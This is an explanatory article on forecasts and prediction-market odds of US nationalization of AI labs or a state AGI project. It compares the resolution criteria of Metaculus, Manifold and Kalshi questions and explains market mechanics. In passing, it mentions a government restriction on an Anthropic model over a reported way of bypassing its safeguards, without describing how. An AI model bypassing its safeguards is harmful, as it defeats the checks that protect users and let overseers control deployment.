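# Forecasts and prediction-market odds of US nationalization of AI labs or a state AGI project

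## What is being forecast and how the odds are produced

Forecasts of US nationalization of AI companies estimate how likely the federal government is to take over, direct or bypass the frontier labs, the private firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Since 2020 forecasting sites, and more recently betting exchanges, have published running odds on whether the government will step in, usually by a set date. The headline odds range from about 12% to above 70%. A good part of that gap exists because questions with similar titles cover different events and deadlines.

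### Five outcomes

Public debate tends to conflate at least five events. For example, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) uses the word "nationalize" in its headline but is about government ownership stakes in companies, which may or may not bring control.

Hard nationalization means that the state takes majority ownership or outright control of a company. *Soft Nationalization*, an August 2024 essay by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, cites as American precedents the government's majority stake in General Motors in 2009 and its full buyout of the railway Conrail in 1976. Cheng and Katzke use the term "total nationalization" only for full ownership and control, so a 51% purchase ranks just below the top of their scale.

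Soft nationalization means that the state gains decisive influence over a company without owning it. The essay that introduced the term lists thirteen families of policy levers, each running from mild to severe. Oversight ranges from monitoring to permanent government liaisons inside the lab, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Management ranges from advisory posts to officials approving or appointing executives. Other levers include security clearances for researchers and licences for large training runs. The boundary between soft nationalization and ordinary regulation is unclear. A commenter objected that government contracts and some kinds of oversight are ordinary regulation, and the authors agreed that the label fits many of the levers badly.

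A state AGI project is a government-led programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". People often compare such a project to the Manhattan Project. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) makes the comparison more specific by considering a project that the US government initiates, that pools the private sector's computing power, and that spends a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes at their peaks. It estimates this spending at about $122 billion to $244 billion a year today.

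President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. According to 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese article, American officials liken its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, and the White House has committed more than $5 billion. That is roughly 4% of what a peak year of the Manhattan Project would cost now. The mission's first 278 projects apply AI to fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, and the government's site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, presents it as an AI-for-science initiative. It is therefore a state AI programme, but not a project to build AGI.

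The fourth outcome is compulsion under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence needs. Most often, the supplier must fill the government's order before others but stays private. Berg and Ho count more than 100 invocations during the COVID pandemic. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the law to make AI developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters. This gave the state more visibility without seizing anything, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

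The last category is a minority equity stake, where the government owns part of a company and private holders keep the rest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a 5% public stake in each leading AI company, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The size of a stake is a poor guide to the power it gives, because an ordinary 5% holding may carry almost no say, while a "golden share", a special share with a veto over major decisions, can carry a great deal.

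These events can happen separately. In a hypothetical example, private investors own all of Tamarack, a frontier lab worth $200 billion.

| Outcome | What happens to Tamarack | Why the other four do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hard nationalization | It runs out of cash. The Treasury buys 60% to keep its services running. | The stake is a majority, so it is neither minority nor "soft". Nobody invokes the DPA or starts an AGI programme. |
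| Soft nationalization | It comes to depend on defence contracts, and the contract terms give a federal official a veto over new releases. | The government holds no shares and issues no DPA order. Tamarack goes on building commercial products. |
| State AGI project | The Department of Energy hires its own researchers and builds AGI at a national laboratory. | Tamarack loses some staff to the project and otherwise carries on as a private competitor. |
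| DPA compulsion | The president orders it to run one Pentagon computing job ahead of its other customers. | It does the job, collects its fee and goes back to normal business under the same owners. |
| Minority equity stake | It gives 5% of its shares, without votes, to a public fund. | The fund receives dividends and has no say in anything. |

Odds of 10% on one row and 50% on another therefore need not conflict, but some combinations would. A majority holding is also a stake, so a question that counts any stake must have odds at least as high as one about majority ownership with the same deadline. The same event can't be less likely by 2035 than by 2030. If a question resolves YES on any of three events with chances of 5%, 10% and 20%, its probability must lie between 20% (if the two less likely events happen only alongside the most likely one) and 35% (if no two ever happen together).

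### Why the question became live

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first among its 32 recommendations. It proposed multiyear contracts with AI and cloud companies and a "DX" rating, the top priority level under Defense Production Act rules, for AI supplies, but it did not propose buying the companies. Readers of one forum thread, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), asked whether the betting site Manifold had a market on the idea. It did, with very little trading. One reader thought the contracts looked like soft nationalization.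 In 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, and in June Trump took up the idea of public stakes in the labs.

Aschenbrenner makes his prediction because he expects AI systems much smarter than humans to decide military contests, and expects officials to realize this late and then act all at once. His example is the spring of 2020, when, within weeks of dismissing COVID, the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project developed similarly but more slowly. Einstein's letter reached the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

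Aschenbrenner thinks that once officials are alarmed, private labs will look unfit for the job. The labs can't protect their models from Chinese espionage, which he considers nearly a sufficient reason by itself. Nobody in Washington will want a chief executive to hold what amounts to a nuclear arsenal. And commercial rivals will find it hard to slow down together when a safety test gives an ambiguous result.

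His prediction allows for several legal forms. The project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", he writes, and might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture into which the labs "voluntarily" merge. He could therefore be right even if every market question about majority ownership resolves NO. His case is also strongest as a conditional: if a lab built superintelligence tomorrow, the government would surely intervene. A forecaster with a deadline also has to estimate how likely it is that AI gets that far, and that officials recognize it, in time. Someone who gives 60% to that condition and 50% to a state project if it holds gets 30% by that route, well short of "inevitable".

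*Soft Nationalization*, by Cheng and Katzke, is partly a reply. They point out that several frontier labs sit inside companies worth over a trillion dollars, that a takeover would remove the competition many policymakers credit for the American lead, and that less drastic measures could meet the same security aims. They keep total nationalization as a last resort. The best objection came from a commenter on the paper, who thought these obstacles would matter only if AI were a normal technology, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would get around legal and shareholder opposition. One of its authors replied that ownership differs from control, and that Washington may want control only over uses such as cyber operations and weapons. The author also expected politicians to take several years to become as concerned as researchers, and to try milder measures in the meantime.

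Much of what has happened since fits that milder path. The Cairo Review, writing in June 2026, describes a staged escalation. Governments first demand visibility, through reporting and model evaluations. They go on to attach conditions to training runs and releases, and after that they draw labs into classified work and direct some of their capacity. Outright takeover becomes a serious option only if those stages disappoint, or after a crisis. The article names four things that could speed matters up:

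- a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology
- a major training run that the government learns of too late
- armed forces that have come to depend on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough

The executive order of June 2026 belongs near the start of this sequence. It sets up a voluntary 30-day channel for labs to give the government access to a model before release, and it rejects licensing. Soon afterwards, however, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model over a reported way of bypassing its safeguards. The article concludes that the United States is "not close to formal nationalization" and that soft nationalization is "already underway", but it gives no probabilities. If that is right, a question about hard nationalization in the near term should have low odds.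 The odds on a question about soft nationalization depend almost entirely on how its author defines the term, because some people would say it has already happened.

Forecasts estimate whether the government will take over AI labs, which is a separate question from whether it should. Ackerman (2026) argues for a takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, and R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against one. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into public laboratories if they fail commercially, which is close to what happens to Tamarack in the first row of the table. Forecasters watch such campaigns because they can affect what the government does.

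### From opinions to a number

Metaculus, a forecasting site, asks users directly for probabilities. Moderators review and edit each proposed question, and only the site's administrators can resolve it (declare the answer). The site publishes a "community prediction", a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones.

Suppose five people answer 5%, 8%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The unweighted median is 10%, and it would stay at 10% if the highest forecast rose to 99%. Now suppose the 30% and 60% forecasts are the newest and count double, a weighting invented for this example. The weights sum to seven, the halfway point falls on the fourth forecast, and the community prediction becomes 30%. The community prediction can therefore move a long way because different people have forecast recently, even if nobody has changed their mind.

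Users earn scores when a question resolves, and the scoring formula affects whether they have reason to be honest. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* starts with a naive rule under which the score equals the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A user who believes an event is 70% likely would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by reporting 70%, but 0.70 by reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under a "proper" rule, users get the highest expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, if the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the same user's expected score for reporting *q* is 0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*), which peaks at *q* = 0.7.

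Expert panels also use stated probabilities. Researchers ask a group of specialists or experienced forecasters for their estimates and report the median or average, sometimes after the participants have read one another's reasons. The result reflects one group's views at one time and depends heavily on whom the researchers invited.

*Predicting the future with the power of the internet* explains that traders in a prediction market bet on whether the true chance of an event is higher or lower than the market's current figure, without having to state a probability themselves. Manifold runs such markets with mana, a play currency that users can't turn into cash, and gives everyone 1,000 for free to start. Any user can open a market on any question and later decides whether the answer was YES or NO, although moderators can step in under exceptional circumstances. Manifold first matches a new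 trade with any standing offers from other users, then sends the rest to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy.

How far a bet moves the price depends on how much mana backs the program. In the simplest design, the program holds a pool of YES and NO shares and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. With 100 of each, the price is 50%, and a 50-mana bet on YES raises it to 69%. With 1,000 of each, the same bet raises it only to about 52%. A jump of nearly twenty points on a small Manifold market may therefore come from one person's bet.

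Kalshi and Polymarket, which OddsReference describes as real-money exchanges, list yes-or-no contracts that pay out in dollars on Kalshi and in cryptocurrency on Polymarket. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. For one trader to buy YES at 40 cents, another must take NO at 60 cents, and the winner collects the combined dollar. A market's open interest is the number of contracts outstanding or the money tied up in them.

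### One trade, step by step

A hypothetical YES contract pays $1 if the US government takes majority ownership of a frontier lab before 2029, and nothing otherwise. At 40 cents each, 100 contracts cost a trader $40. If the government takes ownership in time, the trader receives $100, a profit of $60. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $40.

If a trader puts the chance at *p*, the expected profit on the 100 contracts is $100 × *p* − $40, which is zero when *p* is 40%. A trader who believes the chance is 55% expects to gain $15, so has a reason to buy, and that buying pushes the price up. A trader who believes it is 25% can buy 100 NO contracts for $60 and expects to get back $75, and that buying pushes the price of YES down. The price settles where neither side wants to trade more. People read 40 cents as an implied probability of 40% because a trader with that belief would break even betting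 in either direction, ignoring fees and the cost of locking money up for years.

The trader can also sell before 2029. If an alarming headline raises the price to 55 cents next week, the trader can sell for $55 and make a $15 profit, whether or not the government ever buys a share. Some of the money in a long-dated market is therefore bet on what other traders will think next month.

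## How the questions define nationalization and a state AGI project

The hypothetical contract has an unusually clear condition, majority ownership by a fixed date. Most published questions are less clear. Their resolution criteria, the written rules for declaring the answer YES or NO, differ so much that a single event could settle two questions with nearly the same title in opposite ways.

### Questions about a state AGI project

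The oldest of the main questions, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020), opened on Metaculus in July 2020 and closes in 2050. Users forecast a date. The title names no country, so a Chinese project could count. It also refers to both the Manhattan Project, a secret military effort to build one weapon, and Apollo, which was public and civilian. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an argument that copying the narrow Manhattan model for AGI would be a strategic mistake, and that competition with China calls for something as broad as Apollo. Metaculus forecasters can have either kind of project in mind, so the median forecast, February 2028 in a 2026 Metaculus listing, presumably mixes the two.

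Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* is much narrower. Its creator took the tests from Aschenbrenner's essay, and a US government project has to pass all of them:

- at least 200 researchers on the core AGI team move to a secure location
- the project is "primarily in the domain of national security"
- it spends a trillion dollars on computing before the market closes

Aschenbrenner had written "a few hundred researchers", and the market's creator chose 200 to have a specific number. The trillion-dollar spending requirement matters far more than the headcount. Even a project that matched Berg and Ho's estimate of Apollo's peak spending throughout 2027 and 2028 would spend less than half a trillion dollars, and the market would resolve NO. One trader who had bought NO called the conditions "very high".

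Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, set a far lower bar in a 2024 list of forecasting questions, one of which a Manifold user copied as *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*. The question resolves YES if the American or Chinese government invests $10 billion or more in a single AI project, whether the goal is AGI, AI safety or something else related to AI. Nationalizing a lab worth more than $10 billion also counts, as does forcing several smaller labs to merge. Scattered grants don't count, such as the National Science Foundation giving academics $10 billion to study whatever they like.

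Ten billion dollars is about one month of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak rate, and a hundredth of the computing spending in the Aschenbrenner market. One trader who had just bought YES wrote, "oh wow 10B is nothing". Both titles contain "Manhattan Project", but the difference between prices of 70% by 2029 on Carlini's wording and 35% before 2029 on Aschenbrenner's need not reflect disagreement about what will happen.

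### Questions about nationalization and control

Metaculus has a set of questions about who will build the first AGI. One is about whether that group will belong to "a nationalized organization". Another, from 2021, has a similar title but is about "a government project," and it is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2099. Neither title names a country.

These questions are about the first AGI, so the answer can be NO even if a great deal of nationalization occurs. Washington could take over four labs in 2028, and the answer would still be NO if a private start-up reached AGI first. It would presumably also be NO if the government seized the winning lab a week after its success. The two titles also differ in how they apply to a lab that a state founds from scratch, which is clearly a government project, but "nationalized" normally means taking something from private owners. Forecasters have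 nevertheless given the two questions similar odds, 12% and 11%.

The most detailed criteria belong to a market by Nathan Young, a forecaster. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has separate "hard" and "soft" answers for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and other frontier firms, with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Hard nationalization happens if the federal government acquires majority ownership and voting rights. It also happens if the government has "comprehensive control", for example because most of these four conditions hold:

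- all staff become federal employees with security clearances
- the government appoints or approves executives
- the government owns and classifies all of the company's research
- the government is the only legal distributor of its products

For soft nationalization, Young sorts a longer list of conditions into three categories. Meeting any one condition satisfies its category, and the question resolves YES if two categories are satisfied.

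| Category | Conditions, any one of which is enough |
|---|---|
| Management | Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority; two or more voting board seats for government appointees; federal approval of executive appointments |
| Operations | Federal licences for large training runs; permits for large computing resources; approval of big contracts, foreign customers or government deployments; clearances for some researchers; cybersecurity rules beyond the industry standard; sharing research with agencies before publication |
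| Finance | Special government shares with a veto over major decisions; more than 25% of voting shares; a profit cap or compulsory profit-sharing |

The threshold for "soft nationalization" is lower than it looks. One permanent liaison with broad authority and one strict cybersecurity rule would meet it. A lab that sells to the Pentagon may already meet the operations criterion, which includes government approval of any deployment to government customers, because agencies decide what software runs on their own systems. Such a lab would need only a liaison or a golden share to qualify.

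Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* resolves YES if leading news networks or the government describe what happened as a nationalization. It also resolves YES if a US government project becomes the country's leading AI lab, even if the government hasn't taken over a company. A relationship that only resembles the one between the government and military contractors does not count. Aschenbrenner gave the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin as one form his predicted project might take, so his prediction could come true without this market resolving YES.

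Several questions use the word "control" instead of "nationalize". In Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, functional control means direct management, operational control, or the power to override the board and executives on core business decisions or on developing and deploying models. A compulsory purchase with compensation under eminent domain would count, as would a court-ordered receivership that put federal officials in charge. Regulation, investigations and ordinary contract enforcement would not.

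Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* runs to 2030 and is broader. Control by a state government counts as well as federal control, and so does control of Anthropic's frontier models without control of the company. The creator's examples of a YES resolution include a board with a majority of serving officials, credible reports that the government consistently steers the chief executive's major decisions, the National Security Agency copying Claude, and a forced shutdown. Voluntary cooperation and ordinary government contracts don't count. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* applies the same rules to OpenAI.

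Kalshi's one-sentence rule, reproduced in PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project*, says the contract pays if the government has "taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before 1 January 2030. The rule does not define operational control or set a minimum company size. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) has a similar title, but it covers only American companies and projects, and its deadline is a year earlier. Forecasting on it closes at the end of 2027, a year before that deadline. Because the questions differ, the gap between Kalshi's 37% in March 2026 and the 23% in a June 2026 copy of a Metaculus list overstates the disagreement.

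### Two real programmes and three hypothetical ones

The differences are easier to see with the same cases in front of every question. Two of the cases already exist.

The Genesis Mission sounds like a candidate for a state AGI project because officials compare it to the Manhattan Project. Its founding order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), says the country is in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and calls AI an important frontier of scientific discovery. The Energy Department leads the mission, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). ANI's *US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the first projects involve 342 institutions, including 16 national laboratories, and that the aim is to double American scientific productivity. One of the larger awards puts $60 million into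 AI for designing and running nuclear plants. The US Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists the fields as energy, discovery science and national security.

In October 2026 the department added more awards, for a first-year total of 297 projects. The title of its announcement, US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), could mislead a hasty judge, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) reports that a month later the mission's chief, Darío Gil, still described a scientific network, which he called an "Internet of Science," and denied that the office was diverting research funds to the mission.

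The Super Intelligence Force has a name that suggests a state AGI project even more strongly, but it is much less like one because it builds no models and owns no companies. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is a task force that coordinates federal AI policy and consults companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. A week before the announcement, AI executives visited the White House, and Trump said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself.

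The other three cases are hypothetical, and all of them begin in 2027:

- **A government-led consortium.** The president orders OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI to lend staff and computing power to an AGI project under a Pentagon director. Three hundred researchers must get security clearances and move to a secure site. Permanent government liaisons with broad authority stay inside each lab. The budget is $150 billion in all, and the companies keep their owners and commercial products.
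- **A 10% stake.** Anthropic gives the Treasury a tenth of its shares, without votes and free of charge.
- **A secret project.** The Pentagon hires 300 researchers of its own and spends $30 billion on a classified AGI project. The public learns of it in 2032.

The consortium is worth including because experts at the workshop behind *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* thought it was the most likely form for a successful US-led project, well ahead of a nationalized company.

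The verdicts below on the two Metaculus questions are based on the wording of each question's title. Those on the "first AGI" question also assume that the organization in the column builds the first AGI.

| Question | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force | Consortium | 10% non-voting stake | Secret project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony: Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI | Probably no | No | Probably yes | No | Not before 2032 |
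| Metaculus: first AGI from a nationalized organization | No | No | Unclear | No | Probably no |
| Manifold: Manhattan Project before 2029 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Manifold: Carlini's $10 billion project | No, so far | No | Yes | No | No, though the facts fit |
| Manifold: Young's soft checklist | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Manifold: Young's hard checklist | No | No | No | No | No |
| Manifold: first lab nationalized | No | No | Depends on the headlines | Depends on the headlines | Not before 2032, and only if it leads the field |
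| Manifold: functional control of Anthropic | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Manifold: control of Anthropic or its technologies | No | No | Probably yes | No | No |
| Kalshi: operational control of any private AI company or project | No | No | Unclear | No | No |

Neither real programme would resolve any of the questions YES. Genesis comes closest under Carlini's wording, but its budget of roughly $5 billion is too small and it looks more like a set of grants than a single project. If its budget passed $10 billion, traders could dispute whether it counts as a single project. In favour, the mission has one name, one chief and one lead department, and its awards serve official goals, unlike Carlini's example of academics who study whatever they want. Against, it has 297 separate projects. The accord that preceded the Super Intelligence Force doesn't count towards Young's soft checklist, because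 the conditions it might relate to, such as sharing research with agencies, have to be compulsory.

The consortium gets more mixed results across the questions than any other case, although it is close to what many people mean by an AI Manhattan Project. The market with that title, which uses Aschenbrenner's tests, resolves NO. The consortium has the researchers, the secure site and the military purpose, but it falls $850 billion short on computing. It easily passes Carlini's threshold. It counts as soft nationalization under Young's categories, because the liaisons meet the one for management and the compulsory clearances meet the one for operations. It isn't hard nationalization, because the government owns no shares and most staff stay private employees.

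On Kalshi, the resolution depends on whether officials have operational control of a private "company" or "project". The Pentagon director has no say over Anthropic's commercial products, which points to NO for "company". But if the consortium takes over a training run that Anthropic had already begun, officials may well control a private "project". The functional-control market is harder to resolve because its rules conflict. The power to override executives on developing models resolves it YES, and the case may meet that condition. But Anthropic also "remains a private entity" in this case, which resolves the market NO.

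A 10% stake meets almost none of the definitions, as it should if a question is about control. Young's finance category requires special veto shares, more than a quarter of the votes, or some form of profit-sharing. Somebody could argue that a stake taken under government pressure amounts to compulsory profit-sharing, but that would satisfy only one of Young's categories. The "first lab" market could resolve YES if news networks called the deal a nationalization, and people readily use that word for stakes, as the Techdirt headline did. If the Treasury paid for its shares, the deal could also meet Carlini's definition, which includes any investment above $10 billion in a single AI project. A tenth of a company worth $200 billion costs $20 billion, and a lab is arguably a single AI project. Separate questions cover equity deals of this kind. Kalshi has a contract template for "taking a stake",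 and Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* would count an equity-for-subsidy deal above 5%.

### Ownership, control and who decides

A question about ownership is easier to settle than one about control, because company filings and government announcements record shareholdings, and a 51% stake is clearly a majority. But a question limited to ownership can miss the event that people care about. The background to Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* gives as a precedent the 2008 takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies. A federal agency took control of both, while private investors continued to hold and trade their shares. That market counts "ownership or control", which would cover such a case, but its creator has to decide how much of either is enough, including whether a 10% stake counts.

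Control also comes in degrees. In 2026, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. This interfered with the deployment of a frontier model, and power over deployment is part of the functional-control definition. But the restriction also looked like regulation, which the same market excludes. Under the broader Anthropic market, a forced shutdown of the whole company counts as control, but temporarily restricting one model falls well short of that. Most people would probably resolve both questions NO. A series of such orders, each slightly longer than the last, would be much harder to judge because no single order would mark the takeover.

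Question writers have handled such cases in two ways. Young uses a checklist, and traders can mostly agree on whether each item has been met. But some of the results are odd, since a liaison and a cybersecurity rule count as soft nationalization while a 24% voting stake with no other conditions doesn't. The Anthropic and OpenAI control markets instead rely on their creator's "reasonable judgement", with examples as a guide. The creator can deal with situations that nobody foresaw, but traders then have to predict the creator's decision. The examples also leave some ambiguity. Control over a technology should be "somewhat exclusive", yet the Anthropic market would resolve YES if the security agency copied Claude, even though Anthropic would keep its own copy.

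In the case of the consortium, the outcome can depend heavily on the judge's interpretation. Under those rules, Anthropic "independently choosing" to work with the government doesn't count, and forced participation probably does. Aschenbrenner had reason to put "voluntarily" in quotation marks when he imagined the labs merging into a national project. If a president asks four chief executives to join and mentions the Defense Production Act in the same meeting, a trader can't easily tell whether their agreement was voluntary or forced.

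### One company or any company

The odds that any lab is nationalized must be at least as high as the odds for one named lab. How much higher depends on whether labs would be taken over separately or together. If each of four labs has a 10% chance of takeover and the events are independent, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the government would only take over all four at once, the chance is still 10%. The estimate should be nearer to 10% for someone who expects nationalization as a response to superintelligence, because that threat would involve the whole industry, and nearer to 34% for someone who expects it to follow a bankruptcy or a personal feud.

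The word "any" also extends Kalshi's sentence to every private AI company, not just frontier labs. On a literal reading, the market would pay out if a federal agency ran a failed ten-person start-up for a month after a fraud case. That possibility adds something to the fair price, even though such an event would give forecasters no information about what will happen to OpenAI.

Young's market filters the companies it doesn't name by three measures of a frontier model: more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than $10 million of computing to train it, and more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in training. The rules don't specify whether a company must meet all three or just one. The difference matters because leading labs often don't disclose the size of their models, and $10 million is now a low threshold for a training run. The rules are clearer on reorganizations.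 If a lab merges into another organization, the question applies to whichever organization receives its core development team and technology, so a government could not avoid a YES by moving everyone into a body with a new name.

### Secret projects

A market on a state AGI project could resolve NO even if the project existed in secret. A Manifold commenter raised the precedent of the Manhattan Project on a market about Congress funding an AI equivalent. In December 1944 tens of thousands of people worked on the Manhattan Project, but the public had never heard of it, so a market on whether the United States would start an atomic bomb project before 1945 would have resolved NO. Another trader warned that any NO on the Aschenbrenner market would be "quite controversial" for the same reason.

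The worry applies less to the Aschenbrenner market than that trader thought, because a trillion dollars of computing would be very hard to hide. A $30 billion project might stay hidden for a while, but it would fail the spending test anyway. The worry applies much more to Carlini's market. Its title includes the word "public", which could mean government-funded or openly known, and under its criteria the project "need not be secret", which suggests that secret projects count too. The 2027 project in the table meets those criteria from its first year, but nobody finds out until every date on the market has passed.

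The price of YES should reflect the chance that a qualifying project will stay hidden until after the deadline. Suppose traders agree that the chance of such a project before the deadline is 30%, but one in three would stay hidden until afterwards. The chance of a YES, and therefore its fair price, is then 20%. Young's market resolves NO if the facts are still unclear 30 days after the deadline, which is a sensible rule but lowers the fair price of YES. Secrecy matters less for questions that stay open for decades, because a project revealed in 2032 can still count towards a Metaculus question that closes in 2050.

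Insiders can't fully correct the price either. According to Octagon AI, a market-analysis site, Kalshi bars anyone with material non-public information from trading its control contract, along with employees of the agencies that serve as the contract's sources. An official who knew of a planned takeover would break the rules by buying YES.

### Criteria that change after trading begins

On Manifold, creators often settle the meaning of a question in conversation with people who have already bet on it. In the clearest case, a trader asked whether the broader Anthropic market would count the government forcing the company into a federal project to train superintelligence, run as a government-led consortium of public and private organizations. The creator's first reaction was yes, and after rereading the criteria, the creator still leaned that way. The trader, who expected such a project before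 2030, took this as a reason to favour YES. Someone with the same expectation who had read only the description might have bought NO.

The possible targets in Young's market included "Other AI firm" in a January 2025 copy on Manifold and "Other frontier AI firm" in a later copy. One commenter asked whether Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, would qualify, and someone suggested including only companies that develop frontier models. The narrower category should make a YES less likely, but the soft nationalization answer stood at 62% in the earlier copy and 64% in the later one. The market had only nine traders, so the simplest explanation is that few of them revised their bets, though news in between could also have offset the change. Part of the soft nationalization checklist still refers only to OpenAI, apparently left over from an earlier question about that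 company. Read literally, it would make Anthropic's soft nationalization depend on what happens to OpenAI.

Manifold's *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* had a deadline of June 2025. After trading had opened, the creator suggested a threshold of $50 billion to $100 billion in the comments. Some early traders would have seen a $20 billion appropriation as a clear YES, but it would have fallen well short of that threshold. Such clarifications improve a question for later traders, but they can change what earlier traders bet on. They also make a market's price history harder to interpret, since a jump may reflect a comment about the rules rather than news.

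### Resolution councils

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" to give a subjective verdict on questions that no other source could settle. One example is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models by 2040. The government probably won't publish the figure, and in a mixed economy it is hard to tell which spending is the government's. The council would make the judgment calls, and the question would resolve to its best estimate. The paper also suggests using a forecasting group such as Samotsvety for questions with no clear way to resolve them.

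A council is a good way to resolve questions about nationalization. Most of the "unclear" verdicts in the table come from words like "control" and "nationalized", and a few informed people could apply those words to a real consortium more sensibly than someone following a checklist from 2024. A council is also less likely than a lone market creator to lose interest before 2030 and, if its members agree not to trade, less likely to have a bet on the answer.

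The drawback is that forecasters must predict the council's ruling as well as the government's actions. Suppose a forecaster gives a compulsory consortium a 40% chance and thinks the council is equally likely to rule that it counts as control or that it doesn't. The consortium then adds 20 percentage points to the forecast. The council could remove most of this uncertainty by ruling on hypothetical cases before trading opens. The consortium would then add 40 points if the council ruled that it counts, and zero if it ruled that it doesn't.

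Secrecy is a harder problem because council members without security clearances would know only what journalists had found out, and members with clearances could not explain a surprising YES resolution to traders who lost money on it.

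## Community forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus forecasters have mostly put the chance of a government takeover between 10% and 23%. Prices on Manifold range from 14% to 79%, partly because its questions cover more kinds of events and partly because most of them have very few traders. When a figure below is dated "by June 2026", for example, the site showed it in June 2026 or earlier.

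### Metaculus

In late 2024, 69 Metaculus forecasters gave a median probability of 12% that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a nationalized organization. The mean was 14.3%, so a few forecasts were probably much higher than the rest. On the platform's similar question about a government project, 90 forecasters gave 10% at about the same time, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 6% to 15%. By October 2026, the number of forecasters had grown to 97 and the forecast was 11%.

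On a third question, 129 people gave an 87% chance that the developer will be part of a for-profit corporation. This category can overlap with the one given 11%, since a company that is 60% owned by the Treasury could still be run for profit. If there is no overlap, 2% is left for universities, charities and everyone else. If forecasters give 5% to a developer of both kinds, 7% is left.

Forecasters are much more confident that some government will start a project. In December 2024, 71 forecasters gave a median start date of May 2028 on Anthony's question about a Manhattan or Apollo project toward AGI. They put 18.5% of their probability after the end of 2049, which in practice means never. The median moved to 22 November 2027 by October 2025, with 89 forecasters, and to 19 February 2028 by October 2026, with 91.

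The latest forecast also puts a quarter of the probability before 10 July 2026, which has passed. Some forecasters may not have updated, or may think that a secret or Chinese project has already begun. Anyone sure that nothing qualified by that date can drop that quarter and scale up the rest, which moves the median to the date that originally had 62.5% of the probability before it. That date is between February 2028 and July 2033 (the original upper quartile), probably around 2030.

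The forecast that a government project is likely by 2028 seems at odds with the 11% chance that such a project builds the first AGI. The same Metaculus listing has a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, which suggests that the project would usually start more than two years before AGI. Forecasters may expect companies to stay ahead of the project. They may also expect it to work through companies, in which case the researchers who build the first AGI could still be employees of a for-profit lab. Or different people may have answered the two questions, with few comparing their answers.

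The Metaculus question closest to a near-term takeover is whether the US government will take control of any US AI company or project before 2029. The forecast was 20% in autumn 2025, with 82 forecasters. By early June 2026 it was 23%, with 111 forecasters, according to the list of related questions on the Metaculus page for *US restricts compute before 2026?* No other takeover forecast on Metaculus or Manifold has had as many forecasters.

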